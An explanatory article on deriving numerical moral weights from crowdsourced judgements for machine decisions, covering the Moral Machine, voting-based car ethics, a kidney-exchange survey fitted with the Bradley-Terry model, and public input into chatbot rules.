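# Statistical indicators of moral judgement for use in machine decisions

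## From many people's moral judgements to a machine's decision

Statistical indicators of moral judgement are numbers that researchers estimate from many people's answers to moral questions, and that a machine can use to choose between actions that affect people. The idea has no founding text or settled name. Psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists who study voting, and people who train language models have each worked out parts of it, mostly in their own terms. They all start from the problem that engineers keep building machines that make moral choices, although ethicists have never agreed on principles that a programmer could write down.

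Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, describe a choice of this sort. The brakes of a self-driving car fail. If the car stays on course, it hits a wall and kills its three passengers, one of them a young girl. If it swerves, it kills a male athlete and his dog, who are crossing the street on a red light. More people die if the car goes straight, and one of them is a child. On the other hand, the athlete had no part in the car's failure, and many people think it worse to steer into someone than to let a crash happen. No principle with general assent settles the matter. The researchers propose to settle it in four steps:

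1. Collect judgements. People look at pairs of outcomes and pick the one they find more acceptable. The data came from the Moral Machine, a public website about crashes like this one: 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people.
2. Estimate indicators. From each person's choices, a statistical procedure works out how heavily that person counts the number of victims, their age, their health, their species and so on.
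3. Combine them. The procedure merges the individual models into one, which approximates the preferences of everybody who answered.
4. Decide. When a car meets an actual dilemma, its software works out from the combined model how the respondents would rank the available outcomes, applies a voting rule to those rankings and takes the winner.

This example combines the last three steps. The model scores each outcome by a weighted sum of its features. In this case the invented weights are −0.5 for each human death, a further −0.3 if a victim is a child, −0.1 for a dog, and +0.2 if the victim was crossing on red. Going straight would kill three people, one of them a child, and scores 3 × (−0.5) − 0.3 = −1.8. Swerving would kill a dog and one person crossing on red, and scores −0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.4. People differ, so the model treats each person's valuation of an outcome as a random draw from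 a bell curve centred on its score. With the spread that Noothigattu and colleagues chose, the share of people who prefer one outcome to another is Φ(difference in scores), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is Φ(1.4), so the model predicts that about 92% of respondents would have the car swerve, and it swerves. The team reserves this procedure for cases where every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law does not settle the choice.

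Kidney exchanges are a more ordinary example than driverless cars that must choose whom to harm, which are very rare. In these exchanges, patients whose willing donors are incompatible swap donors with one another, and algorithms already determine who receives which kidney. One experiment has estimated weights for such patients from the public's answers.

### What an indicator is

A moral judgement is one person's verdict on a case, for example that the car should swerve. A moral consideration is a feature of the case that counts for or against an action, such as the number of people who die or a promise that someone would break. An indicator is a number that a researcher estimates from many moral judgements and uses as a fallible sign of how much a consideration counts or how widely people hold a view. In the invented example, the −0.5 per death is an indicator of how much each death counts,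 and the 92 per cent is an indicator of how widely people favour swerving.

An indicator differs from a vote, although the researchers' own vocabulary encourages people to confuse the two. Voters choose among the options in front of them, and the count settles the question. The software instead infers what people would have chosen in an actual crash from their answers about other crashes, possibly given years earlier, and they get no chance to hear the particulars or change their minds.

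Unlike a moral principle, an indicator depends on the answers behind it, so if the answers change, the number changes too. Someone who holds that all human lives count equally has a reason to reject a surveyed preference for saving the young, and will not give up the principle because of it. An indicator can still differ from particular answers. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a learning algorithm may well contradict some of the judgements in its own training data. They consider this an advantage because one person's odd mistakes can be averaged out. Averaging can reduce mistakes that vary from person to person, but it does not remove a prejudice that most respondents share.

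The difference between making moral judgements and predicting what people will say is subtler, because the same statistical model often serves for both. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the wording of a dilemma, or the order in which a series of dilemmas comes, can shift people's answers. A system for predicting those answers ought to reproduce the shifts, but a system for making coherent moral judgements might need to remove them. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, all else being equal, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. Nearly everyone might prefer the younger patient while thinking age should only break ties, in which case the 90 per cent would predict their choices accurately but be a poor measure of how much weight they give to age.

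### Describing opinion and saying what is right

These distinctions rest on an older one, between descriptive and normative claims. "Most people asked think it wrong to swerve" is descriptive, and a better survey could refute it. "It is wrong to swerve" is a normative claim about what someone ought to do, and no survey result alone can establish it.

A dispute about a system called Delphi shows how quickly a project can move from describing moral judgements to issuing them. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Given "killing a bear", Delphi returned "it's wrong"; given "killing a bear to save a child", it returned "it's OK". Its makers describe it as a model of descriptive ethics. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reply that a system which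 issues verdicts on whatever anyone types in is normative, whatever its makers intend. One of their examples is the input "drinking coffee if you're Mormon", to which Delphi returned "you shouldn't", turning a fact about a church's rules into an instruction. They also point out that conflicting judgements are to be expected in a description of moral opinion but make a source of verdicts contradict itself.

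Talat and colleagues seem to be right on this point, and their argument applies well beyond Delphi. In the four-step scheme, collecting and estimating can remain descriptive, but combining usually cannot, because somebody has to choose whose answers to include and how to weigh them. Having a machine act on the result certainly goes beyond description. Noothigattu and colleagues do this openly, proposing to automate decisions by aggregating people's opinions because even ethicists cannot agree on the true principles. Whether aggregated opinions can justify a decision is a separate and difficult question.

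### Programming a theory or learning from judgements

The scheme is an alternative to other ways of building moral constraints into machines. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sorted these into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, and the labels are still used.

A designer who works top-down picks an ethical theory and builds the control system around it. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, gives utilitarianism, the golden rule and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as candidates. Song and Yeung (2022), in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, argue that several rival theories remain about equally defensible, so any choice among them will look arbitrary to many people. They also doubt that a programmer could fully implement the chosen theory. To choose the option with the highest expected welfare,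 a utilitarian machine would need the probability of every consequence and a measure of welfare that allows comparisons between people. Rule-based theories require less calculation, but a machine with an absolute ban on harming the innocent would obey it even when one such harm would save a whole country.

Bottom-up design starts without a theory. Wallach uses the term broadly, for learning, simulated evolution and even a sort of moral education for machines, but in the work on indicators it nearly always means learning from human judgements. The main difficulty is that the designer gives up control over what the system learns. Song and Yeung list three forms of this problem. Engineers often cannot tell why a trained system gives the answer it gives. The system can absorb the prejudices of the people who supplied the judgements. A feature that never appeared in the training cases may also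 matter in a new one. For example, Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it is relevant that one possible kidney recipient has made a large donation to medical research and another has not, which a system cannot learn from data that omits donations.

Hybrids combine written rules with learning, and they can have the faults of both. Song and Yeung discuss a system by Anderson and Anderson in which programmers list basic duties and a learning algorithm works out which duty takes priority in a given field. Anyone who rejects the list will reject the result, and the learned ranking may still be opaque and prejudiced. Song and Yeung instead propose that written rules, drawn from several moral theories, make the decision, and that learning be used only for the quantities those rules need. This is nearly the reverse of the indicator proposals, in which the learned part supplies the moral weights.

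Noothigattu's system is better described as hybrid than as bottom-up. Its designers chose the features, assumed that the weights add, and decided to count every respondent equally. These are substantial moral choices, and the 1.3 million respondents had no say in them.

### Where the idea came from

The precursor usually cited is the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether a reasonable method exists for deciding between competing interests, and proposed to look for one by starting from the judgements of competent people about particular cases. A competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, allow for personal bias and be able to imagine having other people's interests. Rawls defined competence by these traits and not by the judge's opinions, because otherwise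 the method would be circular.

He was just as strict about which of their judgements to use. A "considered judgement" comes from someone who has nothing to gain or fear from the decision, has inquired into the facts, has heard all sides, and feels sure of the answer. It must concern a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and must not come from consciously applying an ethical theory. It must also be stable, meaning that competent judges elsewhere and at other times decide similar cases the same way.

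The next stage in Rawls's method, which he calls explication, is to find a set of principles that would give the same verdicts as the competent judges in each case if a competent person applied them deliberately. This resembles fitting a model to data, and Rawls expected that "individual predilections will tend to be canceled out" over many judges and cases, much as Conitzer and colleagues would later hope. But he denied that explication was a psychological or sociological study, and a good fit was only his first test of a principle. Competent judges must also come to accept the principle after open discussion, use it to resolve cases that currently divide them, and sometimes give up a judgement that conflicts with it. Rawls observes that people often blame others for character traits that the person blamed could not have changed, and that many withdraw the blame when someone points this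 out. A statistical indicator gives the people whose judgements it summarises no such reason to revise them.

Jiang and colleagues present Rawls's 1951 paper as a bottom-up method that crowdsources the moral opinions of a wide variety of people. This stretches the paper a good deal. Most answers on the Moral Machine would fail Rawls's conditions, because the crashes are hypothetical and nobody checks the visitors' competence. Rawls also discards all judgements on a type of case if competent judges split three ways, whereas a voting system is built to produce an answer from them. The philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer thought that Rawls's method reduced ethics to subjective opinion. O'Neil (1976), in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends him by arguing that he relies only on judgements that reflect a consensus among competent judges. This defence does not apply to a crowdsourced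 data set unless its makers can show such a consensus.

Around 2017, researchers moved from Rawls's ideas to machines that decide by voting. Conitzer and colleagues noted that a moral AI system need not dictate one true answer where people disagree. It could adopt the values of a particular person or group, or only the values common to everyone, or its designers could proceed by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote". Noothigattu and colleagues built a system based on the last suggestion.

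In 2018 an organisation called EthicsNet offered $10,000 in prizes for ideas on how to crowdsource examples of kind and considerate behaviour for machines to learn from. Watson's *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, which announced the contest, took as its model ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that had greatly improved machine vision. The aim was fairly modest, to build machines that behave about as well as a well-raised young child or a friendly dog. The judges gave up to 30 points out of 100 for viability and up to 10 for attention to different cultures, which may suggest that the question of whose kindness to collect still looked simple.

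### The question in 2026

For most of this history, the machines were imaginary or confined to one narrow task. General-purpose language models now give moral advice and carry out errands for very many people, so how a single model balances honesty against loyalty, for example, affects more cases than any human adviser will ever see. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares the values reflected in the alternatives that people and models propose to two-option dilemmas. When the task was to advise someone, people and OpenAI's GPT-5 had much the same top-ranked values, with protection and justice joint first. The rankings differed more lower down. Adaptability accounted for 6 per cent of the values in the human alternatives and none in GPT-5's, while cooperation made up 7.3 per cent for people and 21.3 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3.

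The standard method of training these models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, already combines many people's judgements. Developers collect people's preferences between possible answers, fit a single scoring model to them, and train the language model to score well. This process involves the same steps of collecting, estimating, combining and deciding, but it mixes moral views with tastes in prose style in one score. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that the method tends to make models' answers more uniform and so to narrow the range of views they express.

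## How comparisons become weights: the kidney exchange study

About 40 per cent of people who offer a kidney to someone they know are medically incompatible with that patient. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. If Anna's husband can give to Boris, and Boris's sister can give to Anna, both patients get a transplant. Three pairs can also swap in a ring, and a volunteer with no patient of their own can start a chain in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient. In *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025) trace the practice from the first swaps in South Korea in 1991 to the first national programme, which the Dutch set up in 2004. At regular intervals, a programme runs an algorithm over all its registered pairs to pick a set of swaps, usually aiming for as many transplants as possible. Large pools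 are too complex to match by hand, and once the rules allow rings of three, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

Several sets of swaps often tie for the largest number of transplants, so an exchange needs a way to choose between patients. Most exchanges use numerical weights chosen by a committee. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked whether the weights could come from the public's answers to a survey instead, and tested the resulting weights in a simulated exchange. They offer the result as a proof of concept and do not recommend their numbers for real patients.

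### Which attributes may count

The team recruited its respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A group of 100 read a short account of the kidney waiting list. Each person then named four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account, and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, and the team discarded attributes that the American exchange already considers, such as medical compatibility.

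Age came up 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. For behavioural health, meaning things people seem to control, such as diet and drug use, the figures were 53 and 5. For general health, such as a cancer prognosis, they were 44 and 9. Dependants came next, far behind at 18 and 5, and the team kept only the top three attributes.

This survey matters more morally than its size suggests, because any attribute it leaves out gets a weight of zero. Its results also depend on what respondents happen to think of. Only 9 respondents proposed criminal record and 4 ruled it out, but Freedman and colleagues suspect that as many as 30 might have accepted it if asked directly. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. The number of dependants may be the most serious omission. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and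 colleagues (2020) described patients by age, drinking and number of dependants, and respondents generally favoured the patient with more dependants.

Most respondents did not accept race as a ground for priority, so the patient descriptions left it out. This filtering kept the procedure from directly learning a racial preference that people might show in their choices but reject on reflection. Attributes correlated with race could still introduce some of that preference.

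### Twenty-eight choices

The team gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes 8 possible patients and 28 ways to pair them. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each should get the only available kidney. Half of them saw each pair with the positions on the screen reversed, in case people favour whoever comes first. On average they spent seven minutes on the survey, or about 15 seconds a choice. They had no medical advice on how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects.

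This gave 289 × 28 = 8,092 choices. The simplest way to summarise them is to count how often each patient was chosen. The 30-year-old light drinker with no other illness was chosen 94.0 per cent of the time, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission 6.4 per cent. To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used a statistical model from the 1950s.

### The Bradley-Terry model

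The Bradley-Terry model treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every player has a positive score p, and the chance that player i beats player j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three invented patients, a, b and c, and 100 people judging each pair. Only the ratios between scores affect the probabilities, so the modeller can fix a's score at 1.00. If 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c, the best fit gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. Dividing the first patient's score by the sum of the pair's scores gives fitted probabilities of 1.00/1.57 ≈ 0.64 for a over b, 1.00/1.40 ≈ 0.71 for a over c, and 0.57/0.97 ≈ 0.59 for b over c.

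Those predictions are close to the survey's 0.63, 0.72 and 0.58 but cannot match them exactly, because two adjustable scores have to account for three percentages. The model requires odds to multiply along a chain. If a beats b at 63 to 37 and b beats c at 58 to 42, then a should beat c at about 2.35 to 1, or 70 times in 100. The respondents chose a over c 72 times in 100, so the fitted scores are a compromise among the three percentages. With real data the fit could be much worse. No Bradley-Terry scores can describe preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

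Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) restate the assumption in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. When people choose among three or more options, the Bradley-Terry model follows from the rule that adding an option never changes the ratio between the chances of choosing the existing ones. The model is also similar to the bell-curve model that Noothigattu and colleagues used for car crashes. Both convert the difference between two valuations into a probability, but Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve and the crash model uses the normal curve.

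The table gives the results for the eight patients. "Healthy" means that the patient had no other major health problem.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Direct score | Attribute-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.132 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.291 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 |
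| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.089 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The direct scores come from fitting a separate number to each patient. They imply that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer the healthy young light drinker to the same person with cancer in remission with probability 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81 per cent. The figure is 91 per cent against the healthy young heavy drinker and 99.7 per cent against the old heavy drinker with cancer. Choices between lower-scoring patients are closer, and the younger patient is not always favoured. The healthy 70-year-old light drinker has a 66 per cent chance of being preferred to the 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer.

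The top patient's predicted chances of winning, averaged over all seven rivals, come to 94.0 per cent, exactly the share of comparisons that patient won in the survey. This match is not evidence that the model is right, because the fitting procedure makes each patient's predicted total of wins equal the actual total. Any error shows up only in the predictions for particular pairings.

Freedman and colleagues also estimated the scores from the patients' attributes, using one weight each for age, drinking and general health, plus a random error term for each patient. The direct scores put the young light drinker with cancer above the healthy young heavy drinker, at 0.236 against 0.103, but the attribute-based scores put the heavy drinker first, at 0.291 against 0.132. On the direct scores, about 70 per cent of respondents would give the kidney to the light drinker with cancer, compared with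 about 31 per cent on the attribute-based scores. Two more neighbouring pairs in the table also change places, so the attribute-based scores rank every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old.

### What a score does not measure

Under this model, a 90 per cent preference is equivalent to a nine-to-one ratio of scores, because 0.9/0.1 = 9. This is not a ratio of importance, as Noothigattu and colleagues warned in the case of young and old patients. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their own top two patients. A score more than four times as high reflects how seldom a respondent would pass over the healthy patient, and does not imply that saving that patient is more than four times as important.

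The scores reflect how much respondents agree. If all 289 respondents used cancer in remission only to break ties, and compared two patients alike in everything else, the fitted ratio would grow without limit. If they thought an attribute was enormously important but split evenly over whether it counted for or against a patient, the ratio would be near one. A survey that records only which patient each respondent chose cannot distinguish a weak reason that everyone shares from a strong one.

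McElfresh and colleagues studied a choice between two kidney patients who are identical, except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Respondents who must choose overwhelmingly give the kidney to the patient who has three, but most would rather flip a coin if given the option.

Forcing people to choose seems to push the undecided towards the more popular patient, whereas they would split evenly if their coin flips simply meant that the two patients seemed equal. McElfresh and colleagues tested this with 15 kidney questions. They let 62 people answer "flip a coin" and made another 60 choose. The people who could flip a coin did so in 275 of their 930 answers. If each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, the more popular patient got 77 per cent of the vote in that group and 83 per cent in the group that had to choose, a difference too large to put down to chance.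 An overwhelming majority may therefore consist partly of people who had no wish to rank the two patients at all.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons for being undecided. A person may be torn between strong reasons, as when a runaway trolley will kill either their mother or a thousand strangers, or may have nothing at stake, as when it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They show that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which this difference has no effect on behaviour, since it treats both states as random variation between two firm answers. Freedman's survey offered no third answer, so its 60-40 splits could reflect a good deal of either kind of indecision.

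### Breaking ties

The matching algorithm uses the weights only at its last step. The software first gives every transplant a value of 1 and finds the largest number of transplants the pool allows. It then searches only the sets of swaps that reach this number and picks the set whose patients have the highest total score.

For example, a pool might have three patient-donor pairs: one patient with type A blood and a type B donor, and two patients with type B blood and type A donors. The type A patient can swap with either of the others but not both, so two people get kidneys either way. Ordinary software chooses between the type B patients based on incidental details of its code, whereas the adapted software chooses the one with the higher score. If the choice is between a three-way exchange and a two-way swap, the adapted software chooses the three-way exchange, whoever the patients are.

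Freedman and colleagues stopped there because no respondent had chosen between groups of different sizes, such as two healthy young light drinkers against three healthy young heavy drinkers. The data therefore do not show how respondents would make such a choice. The seven lower scores add up to 0.48, less than the 1.000 of the top patient, so an algorithm that maximised the total score would save one healthy young light drinker over seven people, one of each other kind. It would take 362 old heavy drinkers with cancer to outweigh that one patient. Probably no respondent believes that one patient should count for that much.

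Some national programmes are similarly careful with weights that committees choose. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) sets out the British rules, which give five criteria in strict order. The total number of transplants comes second, after a criterion that favours exchanges less likely to collapse, and the points for individual patients come last. Those points mostly reward waiting, and a patient gets 50 for each earlier matching run. Barkel and colleagues report that Spain also uses its weights last. The American transplant network instead chose the set of swaps with the highest total points, according to OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019). Each match earned 100 base points, plus 2,000 if the patient had the highest level of antibodies and so was among the hardest to match. One such match was worth 21 that earned only the base points.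 The kidney survey would have produced a trade-off like that by accident, whereas a committee can adopt one deliberately, after public comment.

Using the weights to break ties had a substantial effect in simulation. Freedman and colleagues modelled a pool that patients and donors join and leave every day, in which half of all planned transplants fall through, as many do in reality when a late test or a surgeon rules them out. They ran each algorithm 20 times over five simulated years, and both matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs. Every kind of patient had about the same chance of being matched without weights, but with them the software matched healthy young light drinkers nearly twice as often as old heavy drinkers with cancer.

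Almost all of this change affected pairs in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, which are the hardest to match. Other pairs found partners at much the same high rate under both algorithms. Freedman and colleagues leave open whether it is fair to settle moral ties mainly at the expense of people whose blood type already puts them at a disadvantage.

They then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, which keep only the order, and the results barely changed. In principle the sizes of the scores could matter. Suppose one of two tied solutions saves the top and bottom patients, and the other saves the patients ranked second and third. The first solution has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.340, but the second does under the evenly spaced ones, 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases evidently had little effect on the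 simulated pool.

For this use, the Bradley-Terry model added very little, since ranking the patients by how many comparisons they won gives the same order. An exchange needs to get the order right, and the direct and attribute-based estimates give different orders. The simulations used the direct scores. A real exchange probably could not, because it would have to score patients by many attributes with many values each. Ten attributes with five values each make nearly ten million possible patients, too many to compare one by one, so the designers would have to build scores out of attribute weights. The insensitivity to the sizes of the scores is reassuring, but the reversal in the table is therefore the greater concern.

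### One score for everyone, or many

Pooling the answers also hides who disagrees with whom. An 81 per cent preference could mean that everyone mildly favours the healthy patient, or that four in five people always choose the healthy patient and the rest never do. Freedman (2020) objects in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* that a single set of scores serves the majority every time. In a tie between two healthy 30-year-olds, the light drinker always beats the heavy drinker, although the scores imply that respondents would choose the heavy drinker about 9 per cent of the time.

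Freedman's alternative borrows a model that economists use to estimate demand for products such as cars. It assumes that each person has their own weights for youth, light drinking and good health, and that these weights follow a bell-shaped distribution across the population, which is estimated from the 289 sets of answers. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the software draws one set of weights at random, regardless of the donor's own views, and uses it to value the patients who could receive that pair's kidney. Common views are therefore used more often than unusual ones.

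To compare the methods, Freedman recorded where each recipient stood in the drawn order of preference, from 1 for the favourite type of patient to 8 for the least favoured. The average was 4.06 when the algorithm ignored the patients' attributes, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 3.24 with the random draws. All three methods matched about 62 per cent of patients. The random draws were almost certain to do best, however, because they supply both the weights that the algorithm maximises and the order by which Freedman judges it. The simulation shows that drawing weights at random can give minority views some effect without reducing the number of transplants. It does not test whether the respondents would approve, and some might object that two identical patients can now get different priority by luck.

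Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put the same 28 comparisons to several language models and again found a fixed order. Many of the models ranked drinking above age, the reverse of the human order, and two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. On a separate set of 14 questions, people went against the majority in 17 per cent of their answers, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 3 per cent. Anyone who used these models instead of surveying people would have got a different ranking and missed most of the disagreement.

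It is less clear that modelling people separately predicts their choices any better. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, studied groups of 30 and 80 people, each of whom had made hundreds of kidney choices over two weeks. With one learning method, a separate model for each person predicted 91.9 per cent of choices in the smaller group and 89.9 per cent in the larger, compared with 91.5 and 90.9 per cent for a single model of the whole group. On these figures, individual models were 0.4 percentage points more accurate in the smaller group and 1 point less accurate in the larger, although Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models do better. McElfresh and colleagues tried predicting the next answer with a randomly chosen respondent's model, which did slightly worse than a good shared model. The argument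 for keeping people's views separate rests more on fairness to people with minority views than on accuracy.

Models of individuals can still show differences that an average hides. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people treated a patient's drinking as a sign of how they would look after the kidney, and others as past misconduct. Cousins and colleagues fitted models in which each respondent first simplifies the facts about a patient and then adds them up. Across 40 people choosing between patients with five attributes, these models predicted 90 per cent of choices, against 78 per cent for a Bradley-Terry model of each person. The much simpler ordinary logistic regression reached 89 per cent, so the main advantage of the new models is that they show how each person might be weighing the facts. For one participant, having any dependants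 counted heavily, having two instead of one hardly mattered, and the years of life a transplant would add counted only if the patient had no dependants. A fixed weight per dependant would misrepresent this person's choices, because it would give a patient with two dependants twice the credit of a patient with one.

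## Whose judgements are counted, and about whose conduct

The kidney weights came from 289 people doing small paid jobs online, and a different group might have produced different weights. To settle standing, meaning whose judgements a system should count, designers have to decide whom to ask and whose action to ask about. The second choice matters because people may allow a machine to do what they would forbid a person to do, or the reverse, even when the options and the victims are the same.

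### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website about driverless car crashes, took answers from anyone who visited it. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, more than twice as many decisions as Noothigattu's voting system used. The site opened in English in June 2016 and added nine more languages by March 2017. In each dilemma, a car's brakes had failed, and visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by choosing which of two groups of up to five characters it would kill.

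The software varied nine attributes. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas in a session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 were split evenly among six contrasts: people or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or overweight, and high or low social status. In every dilemma the software also chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, far too many for a conventional survey.

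Because the attributes varied at random, the team could separate their effects. For each attribute, they calculated how much more often visitors spared characters who had it than characters who lacked it, averaged over everything else in the scene. For youth, the difference was 0.49. Since one group always lives and the other always dies, this means visitors spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time and the older group about 25 per cent.

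The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally and, less strongly, women, fit people and people of high status. When Awad and colleagues compared single characters with an ordinary adult, a baby in a pushchair ranked first, followed by children and a pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat. Few governments would probably want a car to act on the criminal's ranking, however many people contributed to it.

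These visitors were self-selected and not typical. Of the 492,921 who filled in an optional survey about themselves, most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. The American visitors were younger and more often male than the American population. When the team reweighted the American visitors' answers to match the population's gender, age, income and education, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, apart from the small preference between passengers and pedestrians. Older and younger visitors leaned the same way on every attribute, as did men and women, and conservatives and progressives.

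These checks make it unlikely that the excess of young men produced the main results. However, reweighting can correct only for traits that the survey recorded, and it did not record people's interest in deciding whom a car should kill. The worldwide figures also depend on where the site became popular. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

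The team grouped those 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference than the others for sparing people over pets. A single worldwide weight for youth would therefore be too high for Japan and too low for Brazil, if the samples reflect national preferences.

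Separate weights for each country would fit local opinion better, but some local differences look like poor guides to what is right. Visitors from countries with more unequal incomes showed a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people (correlation 0.41). The cause is uncertain, but a carmaker that used local weights would tend to give homeless people less protection in more unequal countries.

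### Panels, affected people and experts

A representative panel avoids the problem of self-selection. Researchers recruit people whose mix of ages, incomes and other characteristics matches the population's, so about a thousand respondents can be more informative about a country than a million volunteers. But panels are expensive, and Awad and colleagues judged that testing nine attributes on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be close to impossible. A panel also gives everyone an equal say, including people who have never thought about the subject and people the decision will never affect.

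There is a case for giving more weight to the people affected. Unlike most survey respondents, a patient on dialysis knows what another year of waiting is like. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) cites research arguing that the people a technology harms most are well placed to recognise its harms. But the patient also stands to gain from the answer, and Rawls counted only the judgements of people who had nothing to gain or fear. A sensible compromise is for affected people to help choose the considerations and for people without a stake to weigh them. Patients with children, for example, would probably have mentioned dependants more often than the online workers in the kidney study did.

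Experts can explain their judgements, but an average comes without reasons. In 2017 a German government commission of specialists in ethics, law and technology published guidelines for driverless cars. The commission and the visitors to the Moral Machine agreed that people come before animals, but they disagreed about age. The commission prohibited any distinction based on personal features, while visitors strongly favoured the young. The commission's rule protects the elderly, who were scarce among the visitors, and someone could defend its principle to the family of an elderly victim.

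Expert panels can also fail to settle a question. The German commission approved programming that reduces the number of injuries, but it also forbade offsetting victims against one another. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, written by the Moral Machine's creators for Behavioral Scientist, argues that it is hard to act on both recommendations at once, and that public preferences could decide between them. The creators do not want engineers to code the Moral Machine's results into cars. They think the results should inform policymakers, who may reject a popular preference but should then expect to explain why. This is a much more modest use than the automated voting that Noothigattu's team proposed for the same data.

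When the AI company Anthropic (2026) asked Americans whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used, 43 per cent trusted independent experts, 20 per cent the federal government and 15 per cent AI companies. Answers about AI in general may be a poor guide to whom people would trust with moral weights. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her assembly would deal with the pace of AI development, but a similar body could choose moral weights. Its members would be ordinary people with time to hear evidence and argue, which Rawls's method requires and surveys seldom allow.

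### Asking the public how a model should behave

Language-model developers have run several exercises of this kind. The first to produce a trained model was in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the recruiting company could not match it by race. The organisers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends.

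Participants voted on one another's proposed rules and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because training a chatbot on the rule would not enable it to report anything. An assistant that can send email could report a crime, so the same statement would now raise a moral question.

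The organisers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 95 per cent of a large group and 30 per cent of a small one agree, the score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, so a large group cannot easily get a rule adopted that a small one rejects. The organisers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. This cutoff gave the public's list the same number of distinct ideas, 95, as the list Anthropic already used, and has no moral meaning.

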